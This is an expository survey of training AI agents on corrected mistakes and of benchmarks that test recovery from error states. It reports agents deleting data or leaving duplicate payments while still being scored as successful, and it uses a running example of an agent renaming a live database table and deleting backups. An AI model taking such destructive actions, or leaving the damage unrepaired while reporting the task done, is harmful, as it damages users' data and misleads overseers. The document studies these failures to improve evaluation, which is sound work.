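More corrections do not help if the expert relies on information that the learner lacks. Human demonstrators remember what they did a few seconds ago, while many robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames. To find out why action chunking helps, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used HG-DAgger to reduce compounding errors in a simulated furniture-assembly task. Compounding errors mattered, but the demonstrators' use of memory mattered much more. This weakens the view that chunking helps mainly by limiting compounding errors, at least where demonstrations are plentiful.

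### Language-model agents

With language-model agents, the expert can be a stronger model, which can label thousands of runs. Two groups have adapted the older methods to coding agents, and both measured the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix with a patch that passes the project's tests.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, let a student model begin each task and handed the run to an expert model at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert received the student's history, reformatted to look like the expert's own, with no hint that another model had written it. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the expert then found it, wrote a patch and tested it. Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs whose final patch passed the tests,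 then trained the student on the expert's part of each run, with the student's part as context.

The expert for the larger student, which had 32 billion parameters, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training on a mixture of 961 corrected runs and 961 ordinary expert runs raised the student's score from 31.2% to 39.0%. The student solved 23 more tasks than it did after training on 2,000 ordinary expert runs, a relative gain of 13%. Training on 3,000 ordinary runs raised its score to only 36.0%. The relative gain for a student with 7 billion parameters was 14%. Mixing the two kinds of data worked better than using either alone.

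An agent benefits from seeing its mistakes while it learns what to do next, but not from learning to reproduce them. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained the 32B student on its own part of the corrected runs, it scored 31.8%, losing nearly all of the gain. Training it only on its own successful runs made it worse than before. A run can pass the tests and still contain bad habits, such as reading one file in small pieces more than twenty times in a row, and leaving such runs in the data lowered the score from 40.0% to 36.4%.

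Handing over later seemed to help slightly. Students trained on handovers at turns 0 to 6, 7 to 15 and 16 to 30 scored 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%. The difference between the lowest and highest scores is only eight tasks, so it could easily be chance. But there is another reason to expect later states to be useful. Lauffer and colleagues ran the students and the expert 50 times on each of ten tasks and converted every history into a vector that represents its content. The two sets of histories moved steadily apart from about the tenth turn, even though the students had trained on that expert's runs.

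The handover points were random, so many of the student's openings may have contained no mistake. The expert also didn't always rescue the run. On tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already managed on its own, 62.3% of the mixed runs succeeded. Some of the failures would have happened from a clean start too, but the expert clearly cannot repair every mistake, and filtering by tests removes the runs it failed to repair. The training data therefore contain the student's more repairable mistakes.

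Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. Teacher and student alternated at random from turn to turn, with the teacher's share falling over the rounds, and the teacher labelled every turn. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model specialised in code. Li and colleagues also tried a version in which the teacher completes the student's run, as in AggreVaTe, and compared both with three common ways to train an agent. Their formula puts all of these in one form. Each method adjusts the policy to increase

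$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

and the methods differ in where the states $s$ come from, who supplies the action $a$, and what weight $w$ it gets. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, out of the 466 that would run on their system.

| Training method | States | Actions | Weight | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 11.2 | 7.7 |
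| Reinforcement learning | student's | student's | how well the run turned out | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Behaviour cloning | teacher's | teacher's | 1 | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | student's | student's | $\log(\pi_e/\pi_\theta)$ | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Teacher completes the run | student's, then teacher's | teacher's | 1 | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger | mixed | teacher's | 1 | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Reinforcement learning trains the agent on states it reaches itself, without a teacher whose skill would limit what it can learn. But it gives only one score for a whole run. If the table agent fails, the eight sensible steps before the rename are penalized as much as the rename itself. GRPO, the variant that Li and colleagues tested, compares several attempts at the same task, so the agent learns nothing if they all fail, which is common for a weak model on hard tasks.

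In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone and gets feedback on every word. The weight is positive for words to which the teacher's policy, $\pi_e$, gives a higher probability than the student does, and negative for the rest. At step 9, it would make the rename of `customers` less likely without supplying the right command, which a DAgger label does supply. Distillation also needs the teacher's exact probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models often do not provide. And a weak student that acts alone spends most of its early runs in hopeless states. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4B student reached 13% on a 100-task subset with distillation and 20% with DAgger.

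DAgger beat the next best established method by 3.9 percentage points for the 4B student and 3.6 for the 8B student, or about 17 or 18 tasks each. Leads this large at both scales are reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that DAgger is better. On 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, it led by only one and three tasks, respectively. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker because that method used only 293 training tasks, while the others had 2,338.

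Most of the improvement over the untrained 4B model came from submitting patches more often, not from recovering better from mistakes. The untrained model submitted a patch in only 52% of its runs, and behaviour cloning alone raised this to 98%. DAgger did not raise it further, but it increased the share of submitted patches that were correct from about 23% to 28%.

Li and colleagues checked directly whether covariate shift had shrunk. They let each version of the 4B student work on 100 tasks and measured, in the contexts it reached, how far its choice of words departed from the teacher's:

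$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim d_{\pi_\theta}}\left[D_{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,\pi_e(\cdot\mid c)\right)\right]$$

This divergence is zero when student and teacher behave identically in those contexts. Under behaviour cloning it fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training on the teacher's runs continued. Under DAgger it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. The later rise under behaviour cloning fits the theory well, since the student was drifting away from the teacher in its own states even as it trained on more of the teacher's data. But the divergence measures how closely the student matches the teacher, not whether its actions are correct, and a student would also learn from a teacher that handles error states badly to handle them badly.

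### Growing a tree of failures and recoveries

Waiting for an agent to make useful mistakes is inefficient because most runs repeat the same few. Bu and colleagues developed RoTS (Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis) to search for useful mistakes. It produces training data for agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, clicks and typing. All runs of a task form a tree, with screenshots as nodes and actions as branches. The system can return to any node by restoring the starting snapshot and replaying the actions that led there.

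The tree starts with four ordinary runs and grows for 32 rounds. In each round, the system extends one successful branch and one failed branch, where both exist. On the successful side it looks for a fragile point, where the agent is likely to go wrong next. It samples several possible next actions at each node, has a critic model judge them, and computes the share $r_i$ that are correct. It then selects the node with the highest score

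$$f_i = (1-r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V_{p(i)}+1)}{V_i+1}}$$

where $V_i$ counts how often the search has already continued from node $i$, $V_{p(i)}$ is the same count for its parent, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours neglected nodes. Letting the agent continue from there tends to uncover new failures.

When a run fails, another model compares it with neighbouring branches, proposes the step where the run went wrong, and writes advice on how to recover. The system replays the run up to the error, and an agent that has the advice continues from the damaged state. Critic models then select correct steps for training from all runs, including failed ones. The training examples contain the history and the correct next action but not the advice, so the trained model has to learn to recover without it.

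Searching for failures and searching for recoveries each helped. A 7B model trained on 100,000 examples from ordinary parallel runs had a success rate of 18.1% on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. With the same number of examples, the rate was 19.6% with a search only for failures, 19.5% with a search only for recoveries, and 21.4% with both. On GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark by the same group that starts agents after a mistake, searching for recoveries helped more. It raised success from 12.1% to 18.1%, while searching for failures raised it to 14.4%.

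Bu and colleagues also compared reflections from people with reflections from agents, where a reflection is a step in which an agent recognises an earlier error and responds to it. They started with 100,000 ordinary steps from human demonstrations and replaced a tenth of them with either human or agent reflections.

| Training data | OSWorld | After a mistake (GUI-RobustEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps only | 15.3 | 10.4 |
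| Human steps and human reflections | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Human steps and RoTS reflections | 18.8 | 19.5 |
| RoTS steps and RoTS reflections | 21.4 | 22.1 |

People working on a computer mostly make slips that they notice at once, such as a misplaced click. Agents more often misjudge their progress or follow a bad plan for several steps. Training a model only on people correcting slips does little to prepare it for these mistakes, which probably explains much of the gap between the two sorts of reflection. However, models wrote and filtered one of the two sorts, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the type of mistake.

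The mistakes in the RoTS data also came from agents other than the trained model, Qwen2.5-VL. Those agents were OpenCUA-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-Plus. The experiment therefore supports using agents' mistakes in place of people's, but it does not show how much more a model would gain from its own.

The success rate on OSWorld peaked at 21.4% when reflections made up 10% of the data, then declined. At 30% it was 14.8%, lower than with no reflections at all. Part of the decline may be due to the loss of ordinary steps, because the total number of examples was fixed and each added reflection replaced one. But Bu and colleagues also saw trained agents waste steps by reconsidering work that was fine. Agents trained mostly on runs that contain a mistake may learn to expect mistakes even where there are none.

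### Corrections go out of date

Training an agent on its own mistakes changes which mistakes it makes. In the last round of HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues collected fewer labels than planned because the car by then rarely reached places where a human had to step in. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge the same effect as a limitation of their method. They recorded the student's openings once, before training, and each update made the student less like the model that had produced those openings. They suggest collecting new openings between rounds of training, as DAgger does.

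Researchers studying self-correction had run into this problem a year earlier in a simpler setting, where a model gets two tries at a mathematics or coding question. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tried supervised training on recorded wrong answers paired with corrections. The model became better at correcting the recorded answers, but not the answers it now gave. Its answers had changed during training, so the recorded errors were no longer typical of its own. Their method, SCoRe, applied reinforcement learning to both attempts by the current model, so the model learned from the errors it was currently making.

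Test cases go out of date in the same way. Suppose a company records the states in which its coding agent has renamed the wrong table, trains the agent on corrections, and then tests it from those states. A better score would show that the agent can now repair that mistake. But the new agent may rarely rename the wrong table, and may instead have started to update the backup script before checking which tables it covers. None of the recorded states would contain that error. To find out how the new agent behaves after its own mistakes, the company would have to run it on new tasks, see where it goes wrong, and start the tests from there, repeating the process each time it retrains the agent.

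## Do standard benchmarks leave these states out?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks that score single steps of a recorded run leave out states caused by the agent's own mistakes, because the agent is always given the next recorded situation, whatever it just did. Interactive benchmarks carry out the agent's actions, so an agent that makes a mistake has to continue from the result. But they start every task from a clean state, and most report only whether the agent finished the task.

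### Scoring the steps of a recorded run

Mind2Web and AndroidControl contain recordings of people doing tasks on websites and phones, respectively, with the correct action at each step. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) describes the offline form of Mind2Web, in which each step is scored separately and the model always receives the correct history. At step 7, for example, the model reads the recorded page and the six correct actions before it. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) scores AndroidControl the same way. A click is right if it lands inside the target's outline, and typed text is right if it matches the recording.

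If the database task were a test of this sort, the agent would lose a point at step 9 for choosing the wrong table. Step 10 would then start from the engineer's recording, with the stale table renamed and `customers` untouched, so the agent would not face the consequences of its mistake. The score would estimate only the agent's error rate in states the expert reached.

The setup can also guarantee that a correct action is available. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) crops each Mind2Web page so that the correct element stays visible, then gives the model up to 64 candidates, including that element. In real use, an agent that has followed the wrong link may find nothing useful on the page and have to go back. *Sentry* (2026) makes the test partly interactive by letting the agent retry after a wrong action. The agent's history may then include a failed attempt, but it stays on the same recorded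 page while it retries, so a mistake never leaves it on a worse page.

Offline scoring is too harsh in another respect, because it counts a whole task as solved only if every step matches the annotation (*Beyond Self-Reflection*, 2026). If an agent matches 90% of steps and its errors are independent, it would be credited with solving only 35% of ten-step tasks. Live scores can be much higher. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same model consistently scored higher live than offline, and attributes this to the room it had to explore and recover. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) found a similar gap on 90 web tasks but attributes it to tasks having several valid solutions, only one of which is in the recording. For example, *DigiData* (2025) notes that a phone user can find an item through the search bar or by browsing categories, while step accuracy typically accepts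 only one route. Both explanations are plausible, and neither comparison separates their effects.

Offline scores can also rank models wrongly. In the 2024 comparison, GPT-4 matched far fewer recorded steps than FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller model trained for the task, but completed more tasks on live websites, though only four more out of 90. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) reports a larger discrepancy between offline scores and success on AndroidWorld, an interactive phone benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-3B matched 56.7% of recorded steps and completed 13.0% of the live tasks, while Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking matched 54.5% and completed 52.0%. Across all six models tested, offline accuracy explained 48% of the variation in live success, though six models are too few for a precise estimate.

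### Driving tests on and off the recorded path

Self-driving car researchers had the same problem earlier. They call a test open-loop if it compares a model's choices with a recorded drive, and closed-loop if the model's own steering determines what it sees next. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models in a simulated city. They measured how far each model's steering differed from an expert's on recorded drives, and how many trips it completed when it drove by itself.

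Codevilla and colleagues found that a model's steering error on recorded drives was only weakly related to how well it drove. Among the half of the models with the lowest steering error, the correlation was 0.39 in absolute value in a town and weather they had not trained on. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included drives in which noise had pushed the expert off course. It reached 0.77 with images from two side cameras as well as the front one. The side cameras pointed 30 degrees left and right, so their images resembled the view from a car facing the wrong way. The best alternative measure of steering error reached 0.65 on the original recordings, so changing the measure helped less than testing the models on a better range of states.

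Two of the models had similar average steering errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed had made a large error in a turn, but the error was too brief to change its average much.

Closed-loop tests are now common in driving research, but not every test that uses a simulator is closed-loop. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark as open-loop because the model plans once from a recorded scene and gets no feedback while a simulator carries out the plan. In Bench2Drive, by contrast, the model drives continuously among simulated cars that react to it.

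The second version of NAVSIM is a compromise. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe a test in two stages. The model first plans four seconds of driving from a real recorded scene, and a simulator works out where the car would end up. The model then plans again from a set of synthetic camera views, which the researchers rendered in advance. These show the scene from positions up to two metres to either side of the human driver's, and from points farther back or ahead. If $s_1$ is the score for the first stage and $s_2^{(i)}$ the score from position $x^{(i)}$, the final score is

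$$s = s_1\sum_i \hat w^{(i)} s_2^{(i)}, \qquad \hat w^{(i)} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x^{(i)}-\hat x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\hat x$ is the place the model's own plan led to, $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and the weights add up to 1. The positions are off-policy, since the researchers chose them around a human's path, but the weights favour those closest to where the model would have gone.

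Across 83 driving systems, this score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best open-loop version. It needed about 13 plans per scene instead of 80. One system scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on synthetic images of the same scenes, and 44.2 on the views from displaced positions. The small drop from real to synthetic images suggests that the larger drop came mainly from the system's sensitivity to being off the expert's path, rather than from the artificial images.

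The test covers only mild departures, however, because Cao and colleagues discarded starting positions that already involved a collision or were outside the drivable area. They validated the score against another simulator and make no claim about performance on real roads.

### Interactive tests

SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld let an agent work in a code repository, at a command line and on a desktop computer, respectively. These tests include error states because the agent has to work with the results of its own actions. But Letta points out that coding agents usually start from a clean repository, whereas real repositories often contain leftovers from earlier attempts. Similarly, *Why Generate a Click?* uses a version of WebArena, an interactive web benchmark, in which every run starts from freshly reset sites and lasts at most 25 steps.

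Agents still make mistakes often. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) ran ten open-weight models on tasks from three interactive benchmarks: τ²-bench (customer service), BFCL (calls to software tools) and AppWorld (everyday apps). An automatic screen compared the changes each agent made to the environment with a reference solution, and flagged at least one possible error in 1,185 of 4,568 runs (26%). Some flagged changes may have been valid alternatives, but the screen could not detect errors that changed nothing in the environment, such as giving a user wrong information.

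Resetting the environment between runs hides some of the damage. If the table agent deletes last month's backups and the tests still pass, the next run begins from a fresh copy and nobody needs the missing files. Step limits, by contrast, can count a recovering agent as a failure. If an agent errs at step 20 of 25 and needs six more steps to notice the mistake, repair it and finish the task, the run fails.

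The table classifies tests by whether the agent can reach an error state. Its last row covers tests built specifically to study recovery.

| Type of test | Examples | Error states | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded steps | Offline Mind2Web, AndroidControl | None | Share of steps that match |
| Recorded steps with retries | The Mind2Web test in *Sentry* | At most in the history | Share of recorded steps completed |
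| Displaced starts | NAVSIM, second version | Mild approximations | Quality of driving |
| Interactive, clean start | SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld | When the agent makes a mistake | Share of tasks completed |
| Interactive, start after a mistake | SecondChance, GUI-RobustEval | In every run | Repair or awareness of the error, and task completion |

### Does the success rate already count recovery?

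There is a good case that standard benchmarks leave these states out systematically. Recorded-step tests exclude error states by design, and interactive tests merge everything that happens into one result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that outcomes alone provide too little evidence for the broad conclusions people draw from them. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reviews evaluation methods and finds that they rarely test whether an agent's way of working is recoverable, and that they look at final safety outcomes but ignore unsafe actions along the way.

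The success rate arguably already rewards recovery, because an agent that recovers from more of its mistakes completes more tasks. There is some evidence for this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tracked the length of the tasks agents can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that METR attributes the growth in that length mainly to better reliability and error recovery.

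To see how much of recovery the success rate captures, let $q$ be the share of runs that contain a mistake, $s$ the success rate in runs without one, and $r$ the rate of task recovery in runs with one. Then

$$\text{success} = (1-q)s + qr$$

Suppose that runs without a mistake always succeed, so $s = 1$. An agent that errs in 40% of its runs and recovers in half of those scores $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%$, the same as an agent that errs in 20% of its runs and never recovers. A score of 80% is compatible with any recovery rate from 0 to 80%.

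The reply is correct for someone who only wants tasks finished under the conditions of the test, since these two agents are equally good at that. But if an unfamiliar tool caused mistakes in another tenth of all runs, success would fall to 75% for the agent that recovers half the time and to 70% for the one that never recovers.

The formula also shows that a one-point rise in $r$ adds only $q$ points to the success rate. Rahman and colleagues found that agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs with a first mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in command-line computer use. With these two rates as $r$ and $s = 1$, the success rates would be 89% and 68% if $q = 0.4$, but 98.9% and 96.8% if $q = 0.04$. The success rate therefore reflects differences in recovery clearly only when mistakes are common.

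Even with complete logs, the values depend on how the analyst counts mistakes. The agent with $q = 0.4$ and $r = 0.5$ fails 200 of 1,000 runs. If 86 of those failures were gradual, matching the 43% that Rahman and colleagues found, and the analyst counts them as runs without a first mistake, $r$ rises from 50% to 64% and $s$ falls from 100% to 87%, while the success rate stays at 80%.

Another problem is that $r$ measures task recovery, and an agent can complete a task without repairing its mistake. Dokme and colleagues restarted agents just after an error and scored the task and the repair separately. In AppWorld, 84 of the continued runs succeeded, but 40 of these left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. This part of the test covered only open-weight models, so stronger models may do better. Rahman and colleagues also found runs scored as solved in which the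 agent had deleted data. The reply is therefore right about finishing tasks but does not cover undoing harm.

### Better agents provide less evidence about recovery

One could measure $r$ from ordinary benchmark runs by finding the runs that contain a mistake and counting how many succeed. The precision depends on the number of runs with a mistake, which is about $Nq$ out of $N$ runs:

$$\text{SE}(r) = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{Nq}}$$

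SE is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The table assumes 500 runs, or one pass through SWE-bench Verified, with $r = 0.3$ and $s = 1$.

| Runs with a mistake | Number of runs | Success rate | SE of success rate | SE of $r$ | 95% interval for $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 86.0% | 1.6 points | 4.6 points | 21% to 39% |
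| 4% | 20 | 97.2% | 0.7 points | 10.2 points | 10% to 50% |

As the agent makes fewer mistakes, the estimate of its success rate becomes more precise, but the estimate of its recovery rate becomes less precise. It would take 2,500 runs to measure the better agent's recovery rate as precisely as the weaker agent's. Smaller benchmarks already have this problem. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so at a mistake rate of 4%, one pass would yield three or four runs usable for measuring recovery. Repeating the tasks would help, but less than the formula implies, because an agent tends to make the same mistakes each time it attempts a task.

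Finding the mistakes is also difficult. Someone would have to read 500 long runs to find 20 with a mistake, and models cannot yet do this reliably. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to locate the first mistake in failed runs. The best results were 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use. If a judge misses mistakes mainly in runs that later succeed, the estimate of $r$ will be too low however many runs there are.

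Developers often replace a benchmark with a harder one when scores approach 100%, which brings $q$ back up. But the mistakes agents make on harder tasks may be harder to repair, so $r$ on the new benchmark may be a poor estimate of $r$ on routine work. The alternative is to start every run after a mistake. With $r = 0.3$, 500 such runs would give a standard error of about 2 percentage points, no matter how rarely the agent reaches those states by itself. These runs cannot measure $q$, so ordinary runs are still needed to estimate how often the problem arises.

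### What benchmark papers and audits cover

Some recent benchmarks do score part of the process. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a test of personal assistant agents, measures recovery quality, which is the share of calls after an error in which the agent changed the arguments or switched tools instead of repeating the same call or giving up. The benchmark finds errors by searching the output for keywords, so the measure mostly reflects how agents respond to visible failures. If the table agent renamed `customers` and the database reported success, the search would find no error. LiveClawBench also reports how often an agent writes to a file it has not read, which could reveal some risky actions before anything fails.

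Surveys rarely treat recovery as a separate topic. Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 benchmark, taxonomy and audit papers from 2023 to 2026, covering 19 benchmarks. They sorted more than sixty kinds of error into six groups: tool use, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety and security, and the validity of the measurements. Neither recovery nor irreversible action has its own group. Recovery appears under long tasks, as a "no-recovery bottleneck" in which an agent cannot detect and undo an early error. The safety group includes severe outcomes but has no separate category for damage that an agent cannot undo. The review recommends reporting partial progress as well as final success, which would show how far an agent got but not whether it had repaired any errors.

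The missing categories suggest that benchmark authors rarely treat recovery as a separate subject, but the review isn't a count of what benchmarks test. Albayaydh and colleagues describe it as a narrative synthesis and built its categories from errors that the source papers had already named, so they could have missed a benchmark that included many recoveries without analysing them.

*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) comes closest to a coverage audit. It scores 15 agent benchmarks 0, 1 or 2 on each of six aspects of behaviour, where 1 means that the tasks involve the behaviour and 2 means that the benchmark measures it directly. Recovery is scored only as part of "control", together with decisions to act, ask, refuse, stop and confirm. SWE-bench Verified, WebArena and OSWorld each received a 1 for control. Only τ-bench and ToolSandbox received a 2, and according to the notes on ToolSandbox,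 it is not primarily a test of when to stop, recover or refuse. A benchmark can therefore score high for control while hardly measuring recovery.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri also acknowledge that the scores are judgments, not the result of several people independently applying the rubric. Three of the 15 benchmarks listed in the text are missing from the table of scores, which has three others in their place. The audit is useful as a rough overview, but it does not establish how often an agent enters an error state on any of these benchmarks.

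Papers that introduce recovery benchmarks often compare them with existing ones. Bu and colleagues describe earlier desktop benchmarks as focusing on finding the right place to click, planning and overall success. Dokme and colleagues include a table comparing their benchmark, SecondChance, with 12 others on eight features, such as natural errors and whether agents are scored on telling the user about the error. Only SecondChance has all eight. Such tables help in choosing a test, but their authors picked the features to explain what was new about their own work.

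Other audits look for faults in the benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested an automatic auditor on 12 defects that the developers of ScienceAgentBench had confirmed, including unsolvable tasks and scoring rules that rejected correct answers. Fixing such defects makes the success rate more accurate, but the rate still doesn't show whether agents succeeded by recovering from mistakes or by avoiding them. No published audit appears to measure, across standard benchmarks, how often agents enter error states and how much of each score depends on what they do there.

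## How can a test start an agent in a state left by a mistake?

Researchers can put an agent into an error state, or something like one, in four ways. They can let the agent work until it goes wrong, replay the start of an earlier run that went wrong, insert a mistake into a run that had none, or break something in the agent's environment without changing its actions. Methods that give researchers more control tend to produce errors less like the ones the agent would make itself.

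### Four methods

*AgentRoboCritic* (2026), a study of frontier models that control robots directly, annotated errors after they occurred naturally. On average across its 12 benchmarks, agents completed 85.7% of episodes with no failed action, 72.0% of those with one or two, and 48.5% of those with three or more. This approach captures the agents' own mistakes at the rate they really occur. But the gap doesn't measure how much a failed action reduces success, because harder episodes probably produce more failed actions. On one benchmark, agents did slightly better with one or two failed actions (75%) than with none (71%). The labels also involve judgment. When a second reader checked 24 failures, the two readings agreed in 21 cases on whether the agent had recovered.

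Replaying a prefix, the opening part of a recorded run, lets a test start any number of new runs from the same mistake. The test either restores a saved copy of the environment or repeats the recorded actions, then gives the agent the history and lets it continue. In SecondChance, Dokme and colleagues restore a fresh copy for each run and verify it before the model acts. They leave the error in place, and if the task involves a customer, a simulated customer replies live to the agent's new actions. In most of these runs, the agent continues from another model's history.

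Inserting errors gives more control over their type and timing. *ParaRecover* (2026), a test for agents that call several tools in parallel, uses some faulty runs from real agents and creates others by inserting 14 types of error into correct runs. The error is in the round just before the handover at the easier level, while several errors may coexist and spread across rounds at the harder level. Insertion can supply many examples of a rare error, but the resulting history may be implausible. If someone inserted the wrong rename into a correct run of the database task, the history would show the agent correctly identifying the stale table and then renaming the live one.

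Editing only the history also leaves the environment unchanged, so the agent would read about a rename that never happened. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) deliberately creates the opposite mismatch. It uses 319 states in which an agent had saved a wrong value. One condition rewrites the record to show the right value but leaves the wrong one in the environment. Another adds a true note about the mistake. Because extra text can itself affect a model, a control adds an uninformative note of exactly the same length.

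Bang and colleagues replay one of the agent's successful runs up to a chosen step, then let a separate policy act until the task is off course. These actions do real damage, and the testers know exactly which earlier state the agent should restore. But because the policy is used to push the run off course, its wrong actions may differ from the agent's usual mistakes.

The remaining method disturbs the environment or what the agent observes. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, which has 400 tasks built from simulated tools. Each task comes in a normal version and four versions in which a tool fails. The failure is either explicit, such as an error message, or implicit, such as a well-formed but wrong answer, and it is either transient or permanent. Every model receives the same faulty response for a given task, which makes comparisons fair. When a prompt warned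 them about tool failures, agents recovered from 81% of the explicit transient failures they met, but only about 28% of the implicit transient ones.

Some fault tests remove a function partway through a task but guarantee another route to the goal, so an agent can't fail just because the task has become impossible. In ToolMaze's simplest tasks, a permanent fault leaves no other route, and stopping counts as recovery. The environment causes all of these faults, so the agent has no mistake of its own to reverse unless it has already acted on a wrong answer.

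Whether the agent caused the bad state itself matters less for some robots. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) starts a robot with an object displaced or its gripper in the wrong state and lets it try to finish the task. A policy that sees only the current camera image can't tell whether it caused the situation, though a language-model agent with a full history usually can.

Whichever method creates the error, the agent needs evidence that something is wrong. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can contain the same injected fault and end the same way, even though only one of the agents saw information that contradicted the fault. If the company in the database example had no login test, the agent might finish without seeing any sign of the mistake. Its failure to repair the rename would then show little about whether it can repair a mistake it notices.

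| Method | Source of the error | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotate natural errors | The tested agent | Real states at their real frequency | Few cases, and harder tasks have more errors |
| Replay a failed prefix | A real agent, often a different one | Many runs from one state | The replay may not reproduce the state |
| Insert an error | The researcher or a separate policy | Control over type and timing | The error may be implausible |
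| Disturb the surroundings | No agent | Identical faults for every agent | The agent has no mistake of its own to repair |

### Recovery-Bench

In Letta's Recovery-Bench, released in August 2025, five models took over Terminal-Bench tasks that gpt-4o-mini had started in a clean environment and failed. The five models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4.1.

Depending on the handover condition, the new model received the altered environment alone, with a summary of the earlier actions, or with the full action history. Scores fell as the record of earlier actions became fuller.

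The models averaged 26.3% on the original Terminal-Bench and 11.2% on Recovery-Bench, a relative fall of 57%. The ranking also changed. GPT-5 came first on Recovery-Bench despite scoring only 20.2% from a clean start, while Claude 4 Sonnet, which had the best clean-start score at 34.8%, came third. o4-mini had the lowest clean-start score but did much better than GPT-4.1 at recovery.

The test does not control error depth, the number of steps between the root mistake and the new agent taking over. One failed run might contain a single wrong command near the end, while another might contain fifty commands based on a mistake at step 2. A run in which gpt-4o-mini did sensible work but stopped too soon would also count as a failure, even though it left nothing to repair.

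### How much of the fall is due to harder tasks?

The two averages cover different sets of tasks, because Recovery-Bench leaves out the Terminal-Bench tasks that gpt-4o-mini can solve. The remaining tasks are probably harder, so scores would fall somewhat even in a clean environment.

A simple calculation gives an upper limit for this effect. Suppose gpt-4o-mini solved $w$ percent of the tasks, and the stronger models solved every one of those too. Their average score from a clean start on the remaining tasks would be

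$$\frac{26.3-w}{100-w}$$

With $w = 10$, this is 18.1%, so the selection of tasks would explain 8.2 of the 15.1 points lost. With $w = 17$, it is 11.2%, and selection would explain the whole fall. The stronger models probably did not solve all of gpt-4o-mini's tasks every time, so the true effect of selection should be smaller. Letta's announcement gives neither gpt-4o-mini's success rate nor the other models' clean-start scores on the retained tasks. Without those clean-start scores as a control, the 57% fall can't be attributed to the mistakes alone.

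The differences between the three handover conditions are more reliable, assuming all three used the same tasks. The change in ranking is also hard to explain by selection. Claude 4 Sonnet led GPT-5 by 14.6 points from a clean start. Selection could erase that lead only if Claude 4 Sonnet had solved more of the tasks that gpt-4o-mini solved than GPT-5 did, by a margin equal to 14.6% of the whole benchmark. That seems unlikely, because those tasks were easy enough for the weakest model to solve.

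The reason for the change is less clear. The abstract of *Recovery-Bench*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, also reports that GPT-5 underperformed in the clean setting and improved significantly in recovery. GPT-5 may be good at recovery, or something about the clean setting may have lowered its score there. Letta concludes that resilience to earlier errors is not correlated with raw problem-solving strength, but five models are too few to establish that.

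The control needs several runs per task, because a single failure from a clean start does not prove that the agent can't do the task. *TACIT-Switch* (2026), which studies when a cheap model should hand over to a stronger one, includes 65 tasks that both models had failed from a clean start. The stronger model solved 12 of them when it took over the cheap model's run after 16 actions. Some of these successes may be luck. In others, the cheap model may have done useful work before it got stuck, so a failed prefix can help as well as harm.

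*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) selects tasks more strictly. Its benchmark, OS-RecoveryEval, tests recovery in tasks that span several desktop applications, and uses an agent's failure on a task only if the agent failed all three attempts from a clean start. Such an agent may still sometimes succeed from a clean start, since one that solves a task 30% of the time fails three times in a row 34% of the time. Some successful "recoveries" could therefore be successes that a fourth clean attempt would also have produced, so the control needs new clean-start runs rather than the three used for selection.

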